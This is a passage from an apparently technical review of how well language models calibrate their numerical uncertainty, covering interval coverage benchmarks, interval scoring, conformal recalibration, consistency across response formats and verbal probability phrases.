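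The wording may partly explain this very low coverage. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually reflects only sampling error. If a survey of 500 people finds a rate of 20%, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%. A model that answers in this sense gives the survey's sampling error and leaves out its own uncertainty about what the survey found.

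Forecasting questions gave better results. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) used 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, including one about the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. Eleven models could search an archive of about 320,000 articles before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Most models covered more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000.

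Newer models have the same problem. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game. They played eight games to turn 60, then replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and gave percentiles for later quantities, such as the number of technologies that the five civilizations would have. The ranges between the 5th and 95th percentiles contained 22 to 77% of the replayed values. Most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

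| Source | What the models estimated | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs are Overconfident* | Orders of magnitude | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Health, personality and job statistics | 95% | 9–44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Quantities in the news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Quantities in a strategy game | 90% | 22–77% |

The questions differ too much between benchmarks to use these figures to rank the models or show progress over time. Within a single benchmark, though, more capable models usually do better.

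### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

An interval can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong. In FreeCiv, the centre was often too low. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time.

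A simple baseline that added the changes seen in the other games to a quantity's current value did much better than the models on FreeCiv. Its average error score was 0.070, while the best model's was 0.402 (lower is better). The models had not seen the other games, so they seem mainly to have underestimated how fast a civilization grows.

Hobor and colleagues also found misplaced intervals. For percentages from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

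Misplaced intervals are still a failure to express uncertainty. A forecaster who knows little about health surveys should give a wider interval to allow for a badly wrong central estimate.

### Scoring width and misses together

A model can get high coverage by giving very wide intervals, since "between zero and a trillion" will nearly always contain the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* and Qin and Andriushchenko therefore use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the true value to the nearest bound, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability assigned to values outside the interval, so the multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval.

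If a building turns out to be 350 m tall, a 90% interval of 270 to 330 m is 60 m wide and misses by 20 m, so it scores 60 + 20 × 20 = 460. An interval of 218 to 382 m contains the height and scores only its width, 164. If the building were 310 m tall, the narrow interval would have the better (lower) score, 60 against 164. For someone whose belief about the height is a normal distribution with a median of 300 m and a standard deviation of 50 m, the expected scores are about 397 for the narrow interval and 206 for the wide one.

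Because of the multiplier, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its honest interval. Raising the upper bound by one metre always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 points if the building is taller than the bound. The extra metre improves the expected score as long as the chance of a taller building is above 1 in 20, so the best upper bound is the 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the 5% quantile.

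Qin and Andriushchenko compute the score on the logarithms of the values, so that questions with answers in the billions do not outweigh questions about percentages. The score ranks the models differently than coverage does. GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true value slightly less often than GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%), but its score was clearly better because its intervals were more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on both counts, with wide intervals that still missed the true value 32% of the time.

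### Whether intervals widen with the requested probability

If a model's 90% and 99% intervals come from the same distribution, the shape of that distribution determines the ratio of their widths. For a normal distribution, the bounds lie 1.645 standard deviations from the centre at 90% and 2.576 at 99%, so the 99% interval is 1.57 times as wide. The table gives the widths of equal-tailed intervals for three symmetric shapes, with the width of the 90% interval set to 1.

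| Shape | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (flat, with no tails) | 0.89 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Normal | 0.78 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavier tails) | 0.70 | 1 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80, 90 and 95% intervals. All three widened their intervals as the level rose, but too little, so coverage fell further short of the target at the higher levels.

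A model with a normal distribution that is too narrow would show the opposite trend. If its standard deviation were two-thirds of what it should be, its 80% intervals would contain the truth 61% of the time, its 90% intervals 73% and its 95% intervals 81%, so the shortfall would shrink from 19 points to 14. The growing shortfall is therefore some evidence that the models' answers at the three levels do not come from one normal curve. The evidence is weak because a few enormous errors can have the same effect, since even intervals that widen at the right rate would still miss the truth in most of those cases.

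The requested confidence level does affect the models' intervals. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out of the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. By this measure, the requested level influences the models more than it influenced the software developers in Teigen and Jørgensen's study, whose intervals were equally wide at 50%, 75% and 90%.

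The small models in FermiEval look more like the developers. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If its intervals came from a normal distribution that was too narrow, 63% coverage at the 90% level would imply 71% at the 95% level and 84% at the 99% level. With 500 test questions, chance typically moves each rate by only about 2 points, which is too little to explain the 20-point gap at the 99% level.

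The interval scores are also consistent with bounds that did not move at all as the confidence level rose. GPT-4o-mini scored 27.92 at 90% and 237.57 at 99%. Fixed intervals with an average width of 4.6 orders of magnitude and an average miss of 1.16 across all questions would earn those same two scores. At 95% they would score 51.2, slightly better than the model's 55.58. Because the bounds are whole-number exponents, some widening may not show up on individual puzzles. For example, a belief concentrated on three exponents may need the same interval at 90% and 99%. Over hundreds of puzzles, however, some intervals should still have widened to the next exponent.

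*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) fixed the width of the interval and had the models supply the probability. In this preregistered study of eleven models on six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. One set, LifeEval, concerns life expectancy. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This is interval evaluation around the model's own guess, as in Hu and Simmons's study of football fans. American life tables supply the true probability.

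The models gave higher probabilities for wider intervals, but the increase was much too small. For a margin of one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they gave 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

In FermiEval, models supply an interval for a requested probability, and the interval's width seems hardly to change as that probability rises, as if nearly all the probability lay in a narrow band. In LifeEval, models supply the probability for a given margin, and it rises only from 34 to 80% as the margin grows twentyfold, as if the distribution had a sharp peak and long tails. A single distribution could not produce both patterns, but the models and quantities differ, so this is not a contradiction within any one model. Both results would occur if models kept the number they supply close to a default, whatever number appears in the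 question.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, showed much less of this tendency in LifeEval. The five that Michael and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 53.5%, against a true average of 54.2%, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5%, against a true average of 52.8%, and a correlation of 0.48. The reasoning models were well calibrated here, but similar models produce intervals with poor coverage. This resembles the gap between how well people evaluate intervals and how well they produce them, though the comparison is loose because life tables are public and the models may have learned from them.

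### A random slice of the distribution

*LLMs are Overconfident* proposes an explanation, called the perception tunnel, for the flat coverage. Under this explanation, a model has a full distribution for a quantity, but each query uses only a random slice that contains a share b of the probability. The model then reports quantiles of the slice as if they were quantiles of the full distribution.

For the normal belief about the building's height, with b = 0.65, the lowest possible slice runs from the bottom of the distribution to its 65% quantile. To give a 90% interval, the model cuts off 5% of the slice's probability at each end, which is 3.25% of the full probability. The bounds are therefore the 3.25% and 61.75% quantiles of the full distribution, or 208 and 315 m. The highest possible slice gives 285 to 392 m. Every slice gives an interval that contains 90% of 65%, or 58.5%, of the full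 probability.

In general, a slice that starts at cumulative probability s gives a lower bound at s + bα/2 and an upper bound at s + b(1 − α/2). The probability between them is b(1 − α), or b times the nominal level. If the full distribution is calibrated, this is also the coverage, so coverage cannot exceed b. The table compares this prediction for GPT-4o-mini with the prediction from the narrow normal distribution, with both fitted to the result at 90%.

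| Nominal level | Observed coverage | Narrow normal distribution | Random slice, b = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% | 67% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% | 69% |

The slice theory fits much better than the normal distribution, though the fit is not impressive. The best single value of b for all three rates is about 0.65, which predicts 59, 62 and 65%. The observed rates differ from these by up to 4 points, about twice the typical sampling error. Predicting 62% at every level fits slightly better.

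The theory also resembles naive sampling, in which people take an interval directly from a few remembered cases. With b = 0.65, the theory predicts coverage of 65% for nominal 100% intervals and 33% for nominal 50% intervals. Naive sampling with four cases predicts 60% and 34%, so coverage at those levels can hardly distinguish the two.

Repeated queries would be a better test because the theory implies that they contain the missing information. In the building example, the lower bound falls between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full distribution, with every position equally likely. If a tester collects many lower bounds and takes their 5% quantile, it lies one-twentieth of the way up that range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5%, which is where the lower bound of a 90% interval should be.

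The result holds for any b, so the tester does not need to know it. The positions of the lower bounds run from bα/2 to bα/2 + (1 − b), and the point a fraction α/2 of the way along that range is bα/2 + (α/2)(1 − b) = α/2. By the same argument, the 95% quantile of many upper bounds is the correct upper bound. Averaging the bounds would not work, because the lower bounds' average position is the 20.75% quantile.

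*LLMs are Overconfident* proves this result but does not test pooling on a model. A tester could do so by asking a model the same question a hundred times. If the theory holds, the intervals should vary about as much as they do in the building example. If the model returns almost the same interval each time, pooling cannot recover the tails. The theory also implies that a model could have one stable distribution and still contradict itself between calls when the calls use different slices.

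### More reasoning, mixed results

Users of many reasoning models can set the reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it answers. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from higher effort. Across the nine reasoning models, it produced significantly wider intervals relative to the estimates (p = 0.001) but did not significantly change coverage (p = 0.25). OpenEstimate, an earlier benchmark, also found that reasoning effort had little effect.

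Qin and Andriushchenko mostly found better coverage with more effort. These are their results for 90% intervals:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. With about 1,000 questions, each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so only Claude Opus 4.5's 7-point gain is clearly more than noise. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, the models did not answer the same questions at each effort setting. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort because it reached its token limit while still reasoning. The questions it did answer tended to be easier, which makes low effort look better than it is.

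The tasks also differed. Qin and Andriushchenko gave the models background information for each question in their test of reasoning effort, whereas Hobor and colleagues gave them only the question. Reasoning cannot supply a survey result that a model never learned. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, and its median error on the survey questions was about 23% at every level of effort. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when the prompt contains relevant information, though neither study varied that information while keeping the questions the same.

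### Correcting the intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adjusts intervals according to past errors. *LLMs are Overconfident* first measured how far the true value lay outside the model's interval on each of 500 training questions, counting the distance as negative when the value was inside. The method sorts these distances from smallest to largest, takes the 451st for 90% intervals or the 496th for 99% intervals, and moves both bounds of every new interval outwards by that amount. If the chosen distance is two orders of magnitude, an interval from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷.

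If the new questions are like the training questions, the adjusted intervals will contain the truth at least as often as their nominal level, however bad the original intervals were. This guarantee holds on average over questions, so coverage can still be too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones. On FermiEval, the method brought every model close to nominal coverage and improved the average interval score by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

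Hobor and colleagues needed a different version because their answers ranged from percentages to values in the thousands, and no single distance suits both. They divided each error by the width of the model's interval and used the results to set a multiplier for the width of new intervals, so wider intervals grow by more. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset.

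Recalibration changes only a model's intervals, so it does not ensure that they agree with the model's other answers. Suppose a model gives 218 to 382 m as its 90% interval for a building's height and 16% as the chance that the building is taller than 350 m. Under a normal distribution, these answers agree. If recalibration based on past errors adds 60 m to each side, the interval becomes 158 to 442 m, which implies a 28% chance that the building is taller than 350 m. The model still answers 16% when asked directly, so the correction has created a disagreement. The same correction might remove a disagreement for another model whose intervals were too narrow to match its threshold answers.

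Recalibration can also hide a model's failure to give wider intervals when asked for higher confidence. After recalibration, GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals are much wider than its 90% intervals, but most of the difference comes from the correction, which is based on the model's recorded errors. A tester who wants to measure the model's own judgments has to compare the intervals it originally gave.

### Answers can be wrong and still agree

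A model's answers in two formats can fit the same probability distribution and still be badly wrong, so poor coverage does not show that the formats disagree. The models whose 95% intervals contained the truth 9% of the time may have given equally inaccurate threshold probabilities that matched those intervals perfectly.

Comparing the coverage of two kinds of interval is more informative, provided that both have the same nominal level and are given for the same questions. *LLMs are Overconfident* makes this comparison for GPT-4o-mini, using the distribution over exponents given by the model's token probabilities. The researchers add up the exponents' probabilities, starting with the most likely exponent, until the total exceeds the nominal level. They then use the lowest and highest exponents included as the interval's bounds.

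These token-based intervals had coverage of 85, 89 and 90% at nominal levels of 90, 95 and 99%, while the intervals the model wrote itself had coverage of 63, 59 and 64%. Despite their higher coverage, the token-based intervals had a worse interval score than the written ones at the 90% level (33.32 against 27.92), but they scored better at the two higher levels.

At the 99% level, the gap in coverage is 26 percentage points, so on at least 26% of the puzzles the token-based interval contained the truth and the written one did not. The cause of this disagreement is unclear because the response format, the readout and the text before the answer all changed at once. The model could reason briefly before writing an interval, whereas the token probabilities came from the first token of a bare number.

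## Experiments that change only the response format

A more direct test of consistency changes only the response format and takes both answers from the text the model writes. Jhang ran such a test in a preregistered study in November 2026. The main experiment collected about 22,000 answers from six model configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

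### One number or five weighted estimates

In the direct format, the model gives one number, while in the other it gives five estimates and assigns each a weight for how likely it is to be correct. Jhang then takes the weighted mean. For the question about Tomasz the birdwatcher, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer was 2% and the weighted mean was 1.925%.

If a model is coherent, the single probability it gives should equal the weighted mean of its five estimates. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 40% or a 60% chance of landing heads should give 50% as the probability of heads on the next toss.

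Jhang used five tasks in which people show well-known biases:

| Task | What the model judges | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | a factual quantity, after seeing a number that is too high or too low | how far the estimate follows the number |
| Hindsight | how likely an everyday event was, with and without knowing that it happened | how much the outcome shifts the answer |
| Base rates | the probability of a condition after a positive test | distance from the answer given by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating on evidence |
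| Conjunctions | the probabilities of two statements and of both together | how far "both" exceeds the less likely statement |
| Defaults | whether an option is better for someone, when a random process has made it the default | how far the default raises the answer |

After dropping tests that preliminary runs had shown to be uninformative, Jhang had 45 left. Eleven held up after corrections for multiple testing and missing answers. At least six of the eleven have nothing to do with the five-estimate format. Four compare conjunction questions asked separately and together, and two compare hindsight questions with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. The confirmed format effects include these four, all from the hindsight task:

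| Measure | Model | Change with five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Error after learning that the event happened | gpt-oss-120b | +10.7 points |
| Error after learning that the event happened | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −4.2 points |
| Shift in the reconstructed prediction | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +4.5 points |
| Shift in the reconstructed prediction | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +1.8 points |

For the error measure, the model is told that an event happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer is close to 100%. Only the increase in error for gpt-oss-120b was clearly larger than 5 points, the threshold Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest difference of interest. This increase could arise because no estimate can exceed 100%, so listing five different values for a near-certain event lowers the average. For example, equally weighted estimates of 100, 95, 90, 80 and 70% average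 87%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a smaller error with five estimates than with a single answer. Since the error cannot be negative, Sonnet's single answers must have averaged at least 4.2 points below 100%, even though the prompt had just reported the event.

For the other measure, the prompt states the outcome and asks the model to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. People who know an outcome usually overstate how predictable it was. In the direct format, which asks for a single answer, four configurations did the opposite, giving lower predictions than in calls that did not mention the outcome. Gemini's predictions at high effort fell by an average of 4.0 points in this format but rose by 0.5 with five estimates, which is closer to no bias.

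Many of Jhang's measures subtract one answer from another in the same format, which hides some inconsistencies between formats. If the five-estimate format raised every probability by 10 points, predictions with and without the outcome would rise equally, so the measured bias would stay the same. The unconfirmed tests are therefore weak evidence that the formats agree.

Asking for five estimates instead of one also had mixed effects on anchoring, reducing it in Qwen3-8B but increasing it in gpt-oss-120b. The prompt showed a number from a random number generator, either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. On Jhang's scale, a model that ignores the number scores 0 and one that follows it completely scores 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.946 with single answers and 0.338 with five estimates. For a 300 m building, the first score corresponds to estimates of about 440 m after the high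 number and 204 m after the low one, and the second to about 344 m and 262 m. With gpt-oss-120b, five estimates raised the score from 0.039 to 0.197. These figures are only descriptive, because none of the preregistered anchoring tests held.

The models answered the base-rate problems so accurately that Jhang ran no confirmatory tests on them. Asking for five estimates raised the average error by about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and slightly lowered it for GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the hypotheses tested on defaults was supported.

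### Asking for weights and using them

In the five-estimate format, the model gives weights, which are then used to combine the estimates. Jhang separated these two steps in a follow-up with four models that do not reason before answering: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. Every problem had a correct answer that the model could calculate. Some problems required Bayes' rule, while others gave the success rates of two groups, or the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall success rate. The table gives average errors in percentage points, and its last column shows how much the answers changed between the success-rate and failure-rate versions.

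| Requested answer | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, success rates | Difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Working, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang compared the weighted mean with the plain average of the same five estimates, the figures differed by less than 0.07 points, so the request for weights evidently changed which estimates the models gave.

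The weights mattered more for a stronger model. In preliminary runs of the main experiment, the plain average of Claude Sonnet 5.5's five estimates was off by 5.89 points on base-rate problems, while the weighted mean was off by 0.88. This would happen if Sonnet calculated the answer, gave it most of the weight, and added the other estimates only because the prompt required five. Hu and Simmons raised the same concern about people who put something in every empty bin.

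Asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single number reduced the error on success-rate problems by 5.76 points on average, but all of the improvement came from Gemma. Across the other three models, the error rose by 2.82 points. Having the models work through the problem first nearly eliminated errors everywhere, so the differences between formats partly reflect how much calculation each one prompts. A model that answers 30% in one format and 46% in another may have done the calculation in only one of them, rather than holding two beliefs.

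### Related questions, separately and together

Jhang also compared asking related questions in independent calls (separate elicitation) with asking for all the answers in one response (joint elicitation). For items like the one about Tomasz, the model judged the probability that each of two statements was true, that both were true, and that at least one was true. The probability that Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club cannot exceed the probability that he drives a truck.

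The probability of both statements minus that of the less likely one was higher in four configurations when each question had its own call: by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.4 and 3.3 for Gemini at low and high effort. The two procedures gave different numbers even for Sonnet and for Gemini at high effort, where this difference still averaged below zero in separate calls, as the rule requires.

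In the joint version, the model can adjust its numbers to fit each other. Potash avoided this problem by using separate calls. The separate answers better reflect what a user gets from a single question, but neither version shows which numbers are the model's "real" beliefs.

The follow-up also included problems with three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The four models judged the options in three ways, and Jhang rescaled each set of answers so that it added up to 100%.

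| Procedure | Average total before rescaling | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with an instruction to total 100% | 102.6% | 9.05 points | 8.67 points |
| Together, without that instruction | 101.1% | 7.63 points | 7.40 points |
| In separate calls | 100.3% | 8.44 points | 6.96 points |

The totals for the separate answers must have fallen well above and below 100%, because rescaling reduced the error by 1.5 points and would have changed nothing if every set had already totalled 100%. These differences cancelled out in the average, which made the separate answers look the most coherent by that measure. A tester should therefore report how far each set is from 100%, not just the mean total.

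After rescaling, the two procedures without the instruction had significantly lower errors than the one with it. The 0.44-point difference between the two procedures without the instruction could be due to chance. Neither of them significantly increased how often the model gave the right option the highest probability.

### Coarser scales

A coherent model should give the same probability on any scale, apart from rounding. For example, 50% is 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 13. Jhang gave the four models problems requiring Bayes' rule and asked for answers on scales ending at 100, 13 or 15. When the problems used percentages, the average error was 6.8 points higher on both smaller scales than on the 100-point scale. When they used counts, such as how many people out of a group, it was 8.2 points higher on the 13-point scale and 11.5 points higher on the 15-point scale.

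Rounding cannot account for this. Whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 13 are 7.7 percentage points apart, so rounding moves an answer by about 1.9 points on average. The models must also have converted their answers badly, or calculated differently when the scale was unfamiliar.

Jhang tried to find out whether models copy numbers from the problem instead of calculating. With percentages and the usual scale, 31% of responses contained a number from the problem, compared with 1 or 2% on the smaller scales. But when Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and counted near matches, the scale made no significant difference. The smaller scales may have lowered the rate only by excluding the original numbers, since a model cannot answer 80 on a scale that ends at 13.

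Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that the models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, the three most common values made up 78 to 92% of all ratings, so a model loses little by having fewer values to choose from.

The results are compatible. Whole numbers from 0 to 20 correspond exactly to multiples of 5%, which models already tend to give. Michael and colleagues also found that models round to multiples of 5%, although reasoning models gave other values in nearly 40% of their answers. A scale ending at 13 matches few familiar percentages. Dai and Wang found that models tended to give round numbers even on irregular scales, which would distort the converted probabilities. The two studies also measured different things, and confidence scores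 can separate right from wrong answers well even when they are far from the correct probabilities.

### Fewer extreme answers, smaller updates

Models tend to avoid the middle of the scale when they give a single probability. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of the 210 everyday inferences in their ProbCOPA dataset. For one item, people rated how likely it was that crops perished after a drought. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then rated each inference 30 times on the same scale from 0 to 100. The models agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely inferences but rarely gave values near the middle.

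People used the scale's middle values, so the scale does not force answers to the extremes. Their average ratings were also stable, correlating at 0.98 with a new group's ratings and at 0.97 when the wording was slightly different.

The models' ratings also varied less than people's, but this contrast is weaker than it seems because thirty answers from one model are more like one person answering thirty times than like thirty people. Middle ratings among people partly reflected disagreement, and people did not closely agree that any inference was about 50% likely. Differences in spread alone do not explain why the models' median ratings still differed from the human medians for these uncertain inferences.

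In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested in October whether the response format contributes to extreme answers. Each item describes a situation and asks for the probability of a statement about it. In separate calls, the model judges the same statement with an added sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. For instance, if people are carrying umbrellas and the ground is wet, it has probably rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival should lower that probability.

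The study compared single answers with five weighted estimates in 15 model configurations. An answer counted as extreme if it was at most 5% or at least 95%. "Movement" is the average change in the expected direction, in percentage points. The table covers seven configurations:

| Model | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one number | Movement, five estimates |
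|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. It also reduced movement in every configuration except Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 2.3 to 13.7 points. The items have no correct probabilities, so the results show that the formats produce different answers but not which one is more accurate.

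Movement is a better measure of disagreement than the number of extreme answers. An answer that changes from 96% to 94% stops counting as extreme, so small changes can cause a large drop in extreme answers. This may have happened with Sonnet, which gave fewer extreme answers but updated as much as before. OLMo-2's movement fell by two-thirds, which is too much to be explained by changes of a few points near the ends of the scale.

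Jhang also changed the evidence itself, introducing the extra sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as fact. Hearsay should move a model less, and it did in 13 of 15 configurations. For Qwen3-8B, switching to hearsay reduced movement by 2.0 points, while switching to five estimates reduced it by 7.9. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 4.8 and 13.7 points. The response format therefore affected these small models more than whether the evidence was fact or hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay had the larger effect, reducing movement by 5.4 points compared with 2.5 for the format.

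Averaging explains part of the lost movement, because the less likely estimates pull the mean towards the middle. When Jhang used only the highest-weighted estimate, the loss fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for Qwen3-8B and disappeared for gpt-oss-120b. For OLMo-2, the loss was slightly larger with the highest-weighted estimate than with the mean, so averaging was not the cause.

OLMo-2 moved in the wrong direction on about 40% of updates with five estimates, compared with about 16% with single answers. Simply compressing every answer towards 50% would not cause this, because each update would keep its direction, and a tester could undo the compression. Noise may be responsible. When Jhang repeated identical prompts in the five-estimate format, OLMo-2's answers differed by 9.5 points on average, more than its average movement of 6.3 points. If the format shrinks the signal more than the noise,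 a tester cannot recover the lost information by converting the answers back.

The spread of the five estimates may carry some information about the model's uncertainty. In GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini, the spread narrowed by 10 to 18% after factual evidence, and was 6 to 11% wider after hearsay than after the same evidence stated as fact. OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern. Jhang looked for the pattern only after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test.

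A smaller experiment in the October study suggests why asking for weights raised errors in the November follow-up. Asking for weights increased the average standard deviation of the five estimates from 6.6 to 15.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.9 to 22.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini. If a model already has the right answer, spreading its other estimates more widely will often pull the average away from it.

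The October and November studies do not independently confirm each other. Jhang is the sole author of both, both use the same five-estimate format, and all six configurations in the main November experiment also appear in the October study.

### Distributions over possible answers

A model answering a factual question can state its confidence in one answer or spread probability across all the possible answers. Its confidence in the chosen answer should be the same either way. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three formats: one answer with its confidence, two guesses with a probability each, and a full distribution that had to sum to 100%. For open-ended questions, the distribution included "None of the above" to cover answers the model did not list.

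The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | One confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 39.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.3 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 14.3 |

The study is about calibration, but its results also show a large inconsistency between the two formats. GPT-4.1 answered about 72% of the questions correctly when asked for a single confidence and 71% when asked for a distribution, so the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy with a distribution must come mainly from lower confidence. If nearly all of the gap is overconfidence, GPT-4.1's average confidence fell from about 98% to 85%. By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B's fell from about 96% to 75%.

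Much of the improvement came from making the probabilities add up. When Wang and colleagues stopped requiring the probabilities to sum to 100%, the gap rose from 20.2 to 39.1 points for Qwen3-4B and from 13.6 to 22.3 for GPT-4.1. Rescaling those unrestricted answers reduced the gaps to 14.5 and 10.9, lower than with the requirement. In Jhang's three-option problems, rescaling also worked better than instructing the model to reach the right total.

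On open-ended questions, however, rescaling made confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers, probably because the model had not listed every plausible alternative and so could not assign probability to the missing ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B was less well calibrated when it gave a distribution over answers than when it gave a single confidence.

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for four answers with probabilities improved calibration on two sets of questions but worsened it on a third. Xiong and colleagues reported that models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100%, and that asking for several guesses reduced the error.

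A stated distribution can also include possibilities that a model almost never offers as its single answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama-3.3-70B gave only two different answers when asked 300 times to name one destination for flights from Indianapolis, but it included 35 destinations when asked once for a distribution.

Asking for a distribution may lower a model's confidence in its favourite answer by making it consider alternatives, or the format may just leave less probability for that answer. Hu and Simmons's experiment on people suggests a test to distinguish these explanations. A tester could ask for a distribution and then for a single confidence in the favourite answer, and compare the second response with the confidence the same model gives when it hasn't first been asked for a distribution.

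### From number to word and back

Models also express uncertainty in words, and a user may later ask what "likely" was supposed to mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase describing that probability. In a separate call, the same model translated its phrase back into a number. Each model made 150 round trips. These are some of the results:

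| Model | Different numbers returned | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 26.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 27.0 points |

The last two models did worse than a model that always returned 50, which would have an average error of 25 points. Mistral 7B's numbers were statistically indistinguishable from a random reshuffling of its answers. GPT-5.4 nano's numbers could be distinguished from a reshuffling, but in another experiment it sometimes reversed the scale, giving high numbers to unlikely events.

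Some error is unavoidable because a phrase covers a range of probabilities. If a model uses k phrases whose values are evenly spread over the scale, each phrase covers 100/k points with its value in the middle, and the average distance from that value is 25/k points. For GPT-5.4's nine values, this average is 2.8 points. Petridis and colleagues treat any error above this level as inconsistency.

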